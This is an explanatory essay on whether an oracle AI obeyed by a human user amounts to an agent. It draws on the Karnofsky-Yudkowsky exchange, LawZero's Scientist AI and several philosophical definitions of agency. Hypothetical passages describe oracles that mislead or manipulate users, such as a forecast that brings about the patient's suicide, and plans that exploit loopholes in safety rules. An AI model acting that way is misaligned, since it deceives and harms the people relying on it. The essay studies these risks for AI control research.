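# Whether an oracle whose answers a human carries out is effectively an agent

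## Oracles, agents and the question at issue

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to people's questions. It cannot move a robot arm or send an email. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the usual definition in *Thinking inside the box*: an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

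The oracle proposal came out of the harder problem of how to control a system far more intelligent than people. Such a system would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom observed that nobody had found a general solution and that the search had gone considerably worse than expected. The designers of an oracle may not know how to give it good goals, but they can limit how bad goals could do damage. A chemist could ask an oracle for a promising drug molecule, for example, but the oracle could not order the ingredients. The three philosophers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

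One objection to restricting an oracle to answering questions is that its user may carry out whatever it recommends. A chemist who always followed the oracle's recommendations would order the ingredients and run the synthesis, so for practical purposes the oracle could act through the chemist. If that is right, the restriction achieves little, and an oracle with an obedient user is effectively an agent.

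### A route planner and a self-driving car

A phone's route planner and a self-driving car illustrate the terms "oracle" and "agent". Each takes in a position, a destination and traffic data, scores candidate routes and picks one. The planner shows the route on a map and announces the turns, and a driver turns the wheel. In the self-driving car, the software sends commands to a motor that turns the wheel.

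An actuator is whatever turns a system's outputs into effects in the world, such as the steering motor in the self-driving car or the driver in the ordinary car. A policy is a rule that assigns an output to each input, such as "turn left" for a particular junction and traffic conditions. An agent is, roughly, a system that selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over how to make this definition more precise, but the self-driving car is an easy case because its software chooses steering commands based on where they will take the car.

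If both cars run the same planning software and the driver follows every instruction, the two cars take the same roads. The policy is the same and only the actuator differs, so it seems odd to call one car's software an agent and the other's a mere source of information. This intuition is behind the worry about an obeyed oracle, meaning an oracle together with a person who reliably does what its answers say.

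But the view from the helicopter doesn't show that the driver chose the destination, can see that the bridge ahead is closed, and can decide to go home. Most of the disagreement is about how much those facts matter once the driver is in the habit of obeying.

### The dispute of 2012

Google Maps was already the standard example in the best-known exchange on the subject. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had looked into the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and decided not to recommend it to donors. Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent and had neglected the possibility of what he called a tool.

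A tool, in this sense, generates information and displays it, and the user may follow it, change the settings or discard it. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no single parameter that it maximizes, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone. In code, a tool and an agent could differ only in the last instruction, which would have the tool report the best action and the agent execute it. He thought that practically all software either worked as a tool already or easily could. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran as an agent on television but could just as well have listed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

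Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. The oracles he had read about were confined agents, either hostile systems held captive or systems carefully built with the goal of answering helpfully. A tool was supposed to have no driving goal. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined an oracle by its output alone. By that definition a question-answering tool is also an oracle, and the disagreement is over whether such a system has to contain an agent.

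Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He accepted that a system which only proposes plans might turn out to be the best design, but objected that nobody could yet specify one. He wrote that "Just make suggestions" is "just more English", which does not by itself restrict a program. A programmer has to supply a criterion for ranking the program's possible outputs, and each obvious candidate has a flaw. If the program ranks answers by how good the results will be for the user, it will rank a falsehood above the truth when the falsehood leads to better results. If it ranks them by how happy the user ends up, it will favor answers that persuade the user to take drugs.

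Yudkowsky borrowed a counterexample to the seemingly better criterion of accuracy from a forum commenter. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient believes it and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at zero cost and makes the forecast correct.

These cases are invented, and Yudkowsky said he was not claiming any one of them was certain to happen. They are not evidence of how a real system would behave, but they make it hard to base much of an argument on the word "display", because a program that displays information still has to choose which information to show and how to word it.

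Karnofsky answered this in the comments under the reply. The program would compute an optimal policy and print it in readable form by a fixed procedure. Another fixed procedure would answer questions about the policy's effects, and no goal would govern either procedure. People would study the printout, adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, and then carry the policy out by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that this could work for a plan of superhuman complexity. He thought the program would have to consider which statements would lead people to understand the plan and which would mislead them. This disagreement matters because, if a good explanation is one picked for its effect on the listener, a system that explains itself well is already choosing outputs for their outcomes, at least in a small way.

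Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky settled what the human intermediary contributes. In Karnofsky's procedure, people first inspect the policy and later put it into effect, but a person who always obeys has given up inspecting it. Yudkowsky held that anyone who decides to build a planning oracle ought to understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He added that he had thought about this a good deal without making much progress on stating it precisely.

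### Why anyone would build an oracle now

Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders far too fast for anyone to approve them. He noted that programmers were generally keener on self-driving cars than on better maps. That observation has held up well. Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes how developers now train the most advanced models by trial and error to complete tasks in the outside world by using software tools and dealing with people. Anyone who wants an oracle today has to make one deliberately, whereas in 2012 one could imagine getting one by default.

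Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), and compare it to the oracles of the earlier literature. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions. Given the data and the theories, each query has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not favor one answer over another for its effect on the reader. Real training would only approximate this, and the paper discusses at length how to deal with the gap.

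LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to pursue the idea, has since worked it out in more detail. Its formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), concentrates on the question-answering core, now called the Predictor. LawZero's plain-language companion piece, *The Case for Scientist AI*, gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

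Two features of the Predictor's training matter most. The training data keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true", so the Predictor learns to explain what people write and has no incentive to imitate it. Training also never uses the results of an answer as a reward, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still forecast what would happen if somebody read its answer, but training never favors one version of the Predictor over another for the results its answers bring about.

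Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among all the Predictors that random initialization could produce, R is the largest share that is dangerous at any single level of score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The authors expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to stay modest, because training contains no signal that points toward harm. These arguments rest on assumptions, as LawZero acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, which also mentions experiments to test them. The system itself is some way off. When LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from NVIDIA in late July, the core components had yet to be trained and evaluated at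 scale.

Before the system releases an answer, separate code uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause a harm the designers have listed, compared with staying silent. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". This precaution is sensible, but it complicates the picture of a pure oracle, because the surrounding code, though not the Predictor, chooses an output for its outcome. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and want any agency in the system to sit in code that people can audit.

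### Three questions

The safety case covers only the Predictor, not deliberate misuse or the safety of larger agentic systems that contain the Predictor. Yet such a system is easy to make. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. If an obedient person carries them out instead, the result is an obeyed oracle. A reader can therefore accept everything LawZero says about the Predictor and still worry about this arrangement. People tend to confuse three questions when they use the word "agent" here.

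**Is the program an agent?** This depends on how the program comes to give one answer and not another. Karnofsky said that tools are not agents. In an older argument summarized in the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky held that every oracle is an agent, because few of the many possible beliefs are correct. Finding them therefore takes a process that optimizes for correctness, and more computing power would serve that goal as it would any other. LawZero uses a less demanding test, under which a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence the outputs. None of these views depends on whether the user carries out the answers, unless the developers later train the program on what users did.

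**Is the program together with its obedient user an agent?** Bengio and colleagues take agency to depend on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). They designed Scientist AI to have intelligence but no goals and almost no affordances. An obedient user can supply both by stating a goal in the question and carrying out the answer, so on this account the pair looks like an agent. But the user was already an agent without the oracle, and a driver with a paper map is one too. The answer is therefore interesting only if the program contributes something to directing the user's actions that a map does not.

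**Does the arrangement carry an agent's dangers?** The main dangers are that a system pursues goals nobody chose for it, deceives people in the process and resists correction. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three ingredients to pose these dangers, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Facts about the program alone do not settle whether this holds when the user supplies the missing ingredients. Showing that the program and user together form an agent does not settle it either, since a driver with a route planner is an agent of a sort and hardly anyone fears that combination. Harm can also occur without any unchosen goal, as when a driver follows an outdated map into a river. The 2026 guarantee does not cover such mistakes, because it concerns only goals that might arise inside the Predictor.

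## The argument that an obeyed oracle is an agent

People usually make this argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An agent is a system that affects the world through actuators.
2. An actuator is whatever reliably turns a system's outputs into effects in the world.
3. A person who reliably does what an oracle's answers say turns the oracle's outputs into effects in the world.
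4. So the oracle has an actuator (from 2 and 3).
5. So the oracle is an agent (from 1 and 4).

Premise 2 requires only reliability, so it covers an obedient driver as well as a steering motor. Yudkowsky mentioned theorem-proving software that follows a mathematician's suggested route to a proof, and it is hard to see why a person could not follow a program's suggestions in the same way. A person can refuse, but a motor can also fail, and the argument concerns only people who in practice don't refuse.

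The weak point is the step to line 5. Premise 1 could mean that every agent has actuators, which is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it because things that aren't agents could have actuators too. It could instead mean that everything with actuators is an agent. The conclusion then follows, but a washing machine would also be an agent, since its controller sends signals to a motor. Premise 1 omits the condition that an agent selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about.

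A more careful version of the argument is that if a program would be an agent with a motor attached, it is also an agent with an obedient person in place of the motor. The assumption is that the program already does whatever planning an agent does, and the only claim is that changing the actuator makes no difference. Karnofsky supplied the clearest illustration of this version, although he was on the other side of the dispute.

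### Karnofsky's last line

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed this question by telephone and then by email, a year before the public exchange with Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, thought the Singularity Institute was working on a real and urgent danger. Karnofsky asked why a powerful AI couldn't simply report what it had worked out.

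His first sketch of such a program had two lines, one that predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action and one that prints the prediction. This program never recommends anything. The user has to think of the action to ask about, and it isn't clear what "doing what the answer says" would mean when the answer is a forecast. Premise 3 doesn't apply to this kind of oracle until somebody adds a rule for choosing actions based on forecasts.

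Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn an oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it which data packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. The program would add a goal and a loop to the oracle's intelligence. Neither is much of an agent alone, but together they would be a very dangerous one. Karnofsky agreed that such an oracle would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He was more worried about a person using it to gain control of the world. He considered connecting Google Maps to a car "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though several companies have since pursued the idea.

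Karnofsky's longer sketch, which Yudkowsky quoted in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, moves the search for an action inside the program. In condensed form it runs:

```
work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome
    score the outcome by what the user wants
    if this is the best score so far, remember the action
report the remembered action
```

Premise 3 now applies, because the output names an action that a person can perform. A user who always performs the reported action has in effect changed "report" to "execute".

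Karnofsky instead concluded from the same structure that it is a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. His reason, reproduced in the post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is that neither of the tool's two steps, nor their combination, is an instruction to maximize anything. This seems right about the program, since working out which move would win a game is different from trying to win it. But it doesn't apply to the program together with a user who always performs the top-scoring action. Together they do pursue the highest score, regardless of which one we would describe as wanting anything.

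The tool's report was also meant to list likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, along with the best action. *Tools versus agents*, a discussion of Karnofsky's distinction, gives the example of an AI whose task is to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A user who reads both plans will choose the second. But the rest of the report is no help if the user carries out whatever is at the top of the list.

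Yudkowsky's reply also supports the equivalence. He counted four components in Karnofsky's sketch that nobody had said how to build: one that understands what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a function that explains the result. A version that carries out its own plans also needs the first three, and a mistake in any of them affects both versions. Real route planners, for example, can't check every route. Some use a fast search method that guarantees only that the route is at most a known factor worse than the best one. The route such a method produces depends on details of the algorithm, and those details affect the trip whether a person drives or the car drives itself.

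Explaining is the only function unique to the tool, and it may not help much. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A user who can't follow this explanation has to take the advice on faith or ignore it, and Yudkowsky expected this to happen repeatedly with a planning oracle. This is one way a user could become an actuator without meaning to.

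### Same policy, same histories

The claim that the actuator makes no difference has a short proof. Take any policy, and let π(a | h) be the probability that it chooses action a after history h, where a history is the record of all observations and actions so far. Let μ(o | h, a) be the probability that the world then returns observation o. The probability of a whole history is the product of these factors, one pair for each step:

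P(history) = π(a₁ | h₀) × μ(o₁ | h₀, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) × μ(o₂ | h₁, a₂) × …

Now suppose an oracle and an obedient person take the agent's place. At each step the oracle draws an action from the same policy and prints the action's name, and the person performs that action with probability 1. The pair therefore performs action a with probability π(a | h), just as the agent did. The μ factors describe the world, so they don't change either, and every history has the same probability as before.

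For instance, suppose the planning software chooses the left turn at a junction 70 percent of the time, and the road on the left is clear half the time. The history "left, then clear" has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, whether a motor or an obedient driver turns the wheel. If the driver sometimes ignores the instruction, the first factor changes and the proof no longer applies.

The proof relies on more assumptions than it first appears to. The oracle must receive the same observations the agent would. Its answers must specify each action completely, and the person must be able to perform it in time. Other people and machines must respond to the person as they would to the agent. Reading the answer must also have no effect of its own, such as frightening the person.

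The argument also assumes that the person's rule for turning answers into actions is trivial. Otherwise, some of the agency would come from the rule. Bengio and colleagues said that a chess-playing AI is goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, and that a classifier is not. Raymond D replied in a comment on their work that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. It would differ from a chess player only in having its outputs labelled "classifications" instead of "moves".

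This is a good objection to drawing the line by the form of the output. But the classifier's ratings lead to strong chess if a person always plays the highest-rated move and terrible chess if they always play the lowest-rated one, so what the pair does also depends on the person's rule for using the ratings. In an extreme case, a person could read a thermometer before each move and then look up the board position in a huge book of brilliant replies. The pair would play superbly, but nobody would credit the thermometer. The person's rule must therefore be as simple as "play the move it names" for the proof to support the conclusion that the oracle is steering.

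### Go stones, chess moves and recipes

The clearest real case is the Go match in Seoul in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher who had helped build AlphaGo, read its moves off a screen and placed the stones, but nobody thought that Lee had lost to Huang.

All the assumptions of the proof hold here, or very nearly. The program only needs to observe the position on the board, the name of an intersection fully specifies a move, and how the player physically places the stone doesn't matter under the rules of Go. But AlphaGo had also learned by playing against itself in games where software updated the board, so it was already choosing moves that led to wins before Huang placed stones for it. The example is persuasive partly because most people would consider the program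 a limited kind of agent anyway. It therefore fits the conditional version of the argument but doesn't support the unconditional one.

A chess cheat who gets an engine's moves through a hidden earpiece is a similar case. Officials who investigate cheating rely on this equivalence when they compare a suspect's moves with the ones that strong engines prefer, because an obedient player's moves match the engine's throughout the game.

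But the world responds differently to a cheat than to a robot arm, so one of the proof's assumptions fails. The organizers of a human tournament would refuse to admit the engine, but they admit the cheat, and the opponent expects to play a person. This should worry anybody who hopes that a human intermediary makes a system safer, because an obedient person would be a more powerful actuator than any motor for some purposes, such as signing contracts, entering buildings and reassuring colleagues.

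The match is looser when a driver obeys a route planner. The pair follows the planner's policy only in choosing turns, while the driver decides how fast to go, when to change lanes and when to brake for cyclists. The coarser the advice, the more of the pair's behavior comes from the person, even if the person never disobeys.

A cook who follows a recipe book exactly will reliably turn its text into a meal. By premises 2 and 3 the book has an actuator, and by premise 1 it is an agent. But a recipe book is not an agent, so the argument as stated proves too much.

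Many recipe books include advice on what to do if the sauce splits or the dough fails to rise. This is a small policy, so the composition proof applies to it, though a defender might answer that a book takes no observations and so has no policy. A kitchen robot with the same instructions would make the same dinner, except where a line like "season to taste" leaves the decision to the cook. But a robot working through a fixed list isn't much of an agent either. Replacing one actuator with another preserves whatever agency the program had, and a recipe book has none.

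Alternatively, the defender could accept that the recipe book is a very minimal agent. That position is consistent, but it makes the conclusion about oracles much less alarming, since a bus timetable would be an agent in the same sense. A better reply is that the recipe's author wanted a good dinner and chose the steps, perhaps after many failed attempts, because they produce one. That is true, but it makes the author the agent, and the author had finished choosing before the cook opened the book.

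### A strong claim and a weak one

When Bengio and colleagues announced the Scientist AI paper on LessWrong, one commenter wrote that if you plan to do the experiments the system suggests, or "act on any advice it gives in any way, then it's an agent". This strong version of the claim doesn't require obedience. By this standard, a weather forecasting program would be an agent if somebody decided to take an umbrella after looking at its forecast.

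The strong claim also implies that whether a program is an agent depends on what its readers do with its answers. If two offices install identical copies and only one office follows the advice, that office's copy would be an agent and the other would not, although both give the same answers for the same reasons. Another commenter made a similar objection, arguing that whether a model is an agent depends on how its developers train it, whatever people later do with its outputs. A further reply was that use matters too, because prompts and surrounding software can bring out agency in a model. Tallinn's master program supports this, but in that case the agent is the assembled system, and the oracle inside it is unchanged.

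However, the half of the comment about experiments is harder to dismiss than the half about advice in general. The design in the Scientist AI paper includes a generator that is more likely to propose experiments that should yield more information. People would then run the experiments and collect the data. Unlike a weather forecast, these proposals depend on an expected result. Bengio and colleagues saw a danger here, since an experiment could also score well by tampering with the source of the information, and they want the design to exclude such plans. A scientist who runs every proposed experiment is considerably closer to being an agent's actuator than a pedestrian who carries an umbrella because of a forecast.

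The weak claim comes from the paper itself, in which Bengio and colleagues write that since users act on the answers, "even a question-answering oracle may be viewed as an agent" that interacts with its environment indirectly. They add that this influence would be concerning if the system had goals in the real world. On the weak claim, then, influence and goals are separate, and the user's obedience gives the oracle only influence. This is much easier to defend than the strong claim, and it still gives a designer good reason to check for goals.

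Bengio and colleagues concede more about requests for action plans, which they write may introduce a degree of agency. Some of the dangers of goal-directed systems could then return even though nobody has given the program a reward to maximize, because producing the most probable plans might come to resemble reward maximization. And if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, a search for plans that satisfy both may turn up a loophole in the rules. They propose a harm check like the one in LawZero's later design, and also asking about an imaginary world in which the answer has no influence. The concession matters for an obeyed oracle because plans are what an obedient user wants from it.

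Raymond D's position lies between the two claims. On this view, it is easy to build some kind of agent out of an oracle by accident once any consistent causal process links its outputs to the world, even if the oracle receives no results back. Raymond D thought people can choose to create agents but was not sure that they can easily choose not to. "Consistent" here corresponds to "reliably" in premise 2. A commenter in the same discussion agreed that an oracle would probably be harmless if only a random process connected its answers to reality, but said that people want to use the answers in very obvious ways, such as asking what code to put into a robot and then putting that code into it.

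In the robot example, the person obeys the oracle only once. After that the robot acts by itself, at its own speed, whether or not the person is still willing to obey. Even if the oracle is not an agent by any definition, the user still has an agent to deal with. So a defender of oracles can win the argument over the strong claim and still achieve very little, if the questions people most want to ask are requests for working agents.

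### What the equivalence proves

For every policy an agent could follow, including disastrous ones, some oracle with a perfectly obedient user would follow it too. Restricting a system to text output therefore can't by itself rule out any pattern of behavior, as long as the text can name the actions and somebody will perform them. This should be decisive against any case for oracles that rests entirely on the output restriction.

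But the proof shows only that such an oracle is possible, not how likely developers are to get one when they train a system to answer accurately. One commenter on the Scientist AI post arranged training methods along a spectrum. At one end, a system takes many actions every second for years and learns from something like a company's stock price. The commenter thought a competent system trained this way was almost guaranteed to be a powerful agent. The reinforcement learning that developers use on current language models, which scores shorter tasks with looser ties to the outside world, is many steps down from there. At the other end, the training score depends directly on the output and not on what the output causes. The commenter thought this method was much less likely to produce a powerful agent, though nobody understands training well enough to rule out an accident.

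Another participant replied that this comparison should hold ability fixed. Agency is useful, so a method that avoids it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power could bring some of the agency back. The participant wanted a way to calculate the net effect and suspected that it might take experiments. The composition proof doesn't help calculate it, because the proof applies equally to programs from both ends of the spectrum.

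The proof also doesn't show what a program's answers are selected for. Imagine two route planners that give identical directions for a year. One picks the fastest road. The other picks the road that takes the most drivers past a restaurant whose owner pays the developer, and for now that is also the fastest road. A driver who obeys either planner makes the same trips as a self-driving car that follows the same directions. Then a faster bypass opens, and only the first planner starts sending drivers along it. The proof compares an obeyed oracle with an agent that has the same policy, so the driver can't use it to work out which of the two policies is in the phone. A driver who just follows the directions may not find out even after the bypass opens.

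## What different definitions of an agent say about the case

As long as the two route planners give identical directions, any definition of agency that depends only on behavior must classify them the same way. Some of the best-known definitions are of this kind. Others depend on how a system works inside, or treat agency as a matter of degree. The various definitions lead to quite different conclusions about an oracle by itself, but more similar ones about an oracle with an obedient user, partly because the user is a person.

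### Judging by behavior

The loosest definition comes from the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quoted this in *Defining Agency* (2009) and complained that such definitions rely on intuitive notions of perception and action. An oracle easily meets this definition, with the keyboard as its sensor and the screen as its effector, and so does a pocket calculator. The oracle is already an agent in this sense before anyone reads its answers, so it makes no difference whether a human carries them out.

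The textbook's definition of a rational agent is narrower. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the 2021 edition's version, under which a rational agent should select the action that it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. An oracle can also satisfy this definition if printing an answer is the action and accuracy is the measure. Because the definition allows any measure, it covers both an agent that maximizes accuracy and one that maximizes its influence, though the two would affect people very differently.

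The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on how well we can predict something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. People find the stance useful for animals and chess computers, but physics works better for a falling stone. Drivers often take the stance toward route planners ("it wants me on the ring road because it thinks the bridge is jammed"), and it works well enough. It is less useful for a program that only returns probabilities. One could say that LawZero's Predictor believes rain is unlikely and wants to be right, but adding the desire predicts nothing beyond what we would expect from knowing that the program is usually accurate. The stance fits a driver with a route planner very well, but it also fits the driver alone.

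Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. As a device, it follows some rule from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Each description gives a probability to the outputs that the system actually produced, and if the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

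P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the outputs averaged over the possible goals, and D is their probability averaged over the possible devices. A thermostat is close to the boundary between agent and device, because "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if the room is cold, heat it" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is clearly an agent, even when it plays without looking ahead, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "its goal is to win at Go" takes one line.

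They tried the calculation on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons. The odds favored the agent description by more than 900 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and the device description by hundreds of millions to 1 when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

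However, the triangle had no goals. The experimenter chose its moves through the simulator, so the triangle was an obedient actuator, and the calculation attributed the experimenter's goal to it. Orseau and colleagues weren't trying to prevent this, since they assume the system has already been identified and ask only how best to describe it. The calculation also gives a planning oracle with a perfectly obedient user exactly the same score as an agent with the same policy, because a change of actuator provably leaves every history equally likely.

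The program alone can get that score too. If an observer treats the obedient user as part of the program's surroundings, each printed instruction is in effect a move, and "it wants to reach the balloon" explains the instructions well. If the observer assumes that nobody acts on the instructions, that explanation makes little sense, and the same program looks more like a device that prints words.

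*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. It objects to identifying agents with a calculation that considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe blocks it optimally, so such a calculation could classify it as an agent.

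### Judging by what is inside

Barandiaran and colleagues thought that behavior was weak evidence of agency and that one had to study how a system is organized. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its own activity.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates that activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

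A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the patient's own body but serves no norm, so it isn't an action. A kitten whose mother pulls it closer for warmth gets what it needs, but the mother is the source of the movement, so the kitten isn't acting.

An oracle fails the first condition because its developers decide where the program begins and ends, and the third because they also decide what makes an answer good. Most robots fail for the same reasons, although Barandiaran and colleagues leave open the possibility of agents that aren't alive.

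The second condition is less clear. A user who carries out an oracle's plan does all the physical work, but that doesn't rule out the oracle as the source of the activity on this account. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining the source by who supplies the energy, but rejected the idea because a gliding bird steers with very small movements while the wind does most of the work. They require only that an agent modulate its interaction with its surroundings, and a few words on a screen can certainly modulate what a person does all day.

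In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) applied the three conditions to a person using a device such as a smartphone, and argued that the two together can be an agent, provided each continuously affects the other. A driver using live navigation meets that requirement, but a patient who asks one question and follows the answer for a month probably doesn't. Tomczyk also points out that the pair meets the conditions only because the person supplies the intention and the values. An oracle and the person who carries out its answers are then an agent only in the sense that a person with a calculator is one.

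### The whole and its parts

Most of these definitions are tests for whether a given system is an agent. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, starts instead from everything involved, including whatever the system is changing. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of targets, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A team building a house is an example, because if somebody removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day. Colliding billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all end up. Flint counts goal-directed agents as one kind of optimizing system and trees as another.

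A neural network that recognizes faces is not an optimizing system, and neither is an oracle that works the same way. An oracle that searches for its answers may be a small optimizing system. Flint's example of such a system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess, and still finds it if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. However, this program's target is a number in its own memory, and it doesn't push anything outside the computer toward a target.

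A driver with live navigation is an optimizing system, because the planner reroutes after a missed turn. A driver who follows printed directions to the letter isn't much of one, since a single missed turn ruins the trip. Both drivers are equally obedient, so obedience doesn't explain the difference.

Flint thought that the question of which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing often has no answer. A person working to make money needs a functioning liver, but it would be silly to say that the liver is trying to make money. Similarly, there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". Other systems, such as a robot moving a vase, do divide neatly into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and a tiny change to the robot's memory can give the whole system a new target.

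An obeyed oracle seems to divide neatly too, because editing the destination on the phone redirects the car. But the house builders' blueprint would also pass this test, and nobody considers it an agent. Changing the driver's mind would redirect the car as well. Kenton and colleagues similarly objected to using this property to find the agent, since a change to almost any part of a system affects the outcome.

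### Degrees of agency

Several writers have abandoned yes-or-no definitions of agency. Kenton and colleagues list six traits that Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. A route planner considers many routes and sends drivers around congestion, so it has some planning and a little consequentialism, but no self-awareness. An obedient user adds self-awareness. The user's obedience adds coherence, because a user who disputes every instruction makes the pair less unified. It can also reduce flexibility, if the user can carry out a plan but not revise it.

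Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose that agency involves seven capacities that come in degrees. The last is autonomy, which means exercising the other six without outside control. They note that people don't usually count AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as an agent, since all it does is predict. They also think an organized group can be an agent, so a group that includes an oracle could be an agent even if the oracle isn't.

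Chan and colleagues are the only ones here who give the human intermediary a place of its own. They name four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective.
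- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far ahead.

On this account, making a system answer questions instead of acting reduces one of the four features, directness of impact, and leaves the other three unchanged. Chan and colleagues compare two ways to produce a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, opens papers, reads them and takes notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. A hypothetical third system tells the user exactly what to type, which link to click and which sentence to copy. It has no direct impact, but the user only follows its instructions, so it matches the second system in underspecification and planning.

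It is less clear how much directness an obeyed oracle has. If any human in the causal chain counts as mediation, directness stays low even if the user always obeys. If mediation requires a human who might actually intervene, directness rises with obedience and approaches what it would be if a motor carried out the answers. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* supports both readings, because its definition mentions both mediation and intervention. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses the same four features, contrasts a chatbot that writes malicious code for a user to deploy with an agent that hacks websites by itself. The obvious reason to care about this difference is that the chatbot's user could decide not to deploy the code. The second reading fits that reason better, since a user who never refuses would not prevent any harm.

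Directness isn't enough for agency either. Chan and colleagues consider many factory robots highly autonomous but not agents, because they only do a fixed job inside a factory. An oracle that only announced when to change a filter would be much like these robots, even if people always obeyed it.

For an oracle that recommends actions, the verdicts compare as follows:

| Definition | Program alone | Program with obedient user |
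|---|---|---|
| Textbook agent (Russell and Norvig) | Yes, with the screen as its actuator | Yes |
| Three conditions: individuality, asymmetry, normativity | No, because others set its boundary and its norms | Yes if each continuously affects the other, but thanks to the person |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Yes, as far as it helps to predict the advice | Yes |
| Agent or device, by the better description | Depends on whether the observer expects someone to act on the advice | Same score as an agent with the same policy |
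| Optimizing system (broader than "agent") | Only if it searches for its answers, and then only within the computer | Yes if the pair can recover from disturbances |
| Six traits (Ngo) | Some planning and consequentialism, little else | More self-awareness and coherence, perhaps less flexibility |
| Four features, including directness of impact | Low directness; the others can be high | Directness depends on whether an obedient person counts as mediation |

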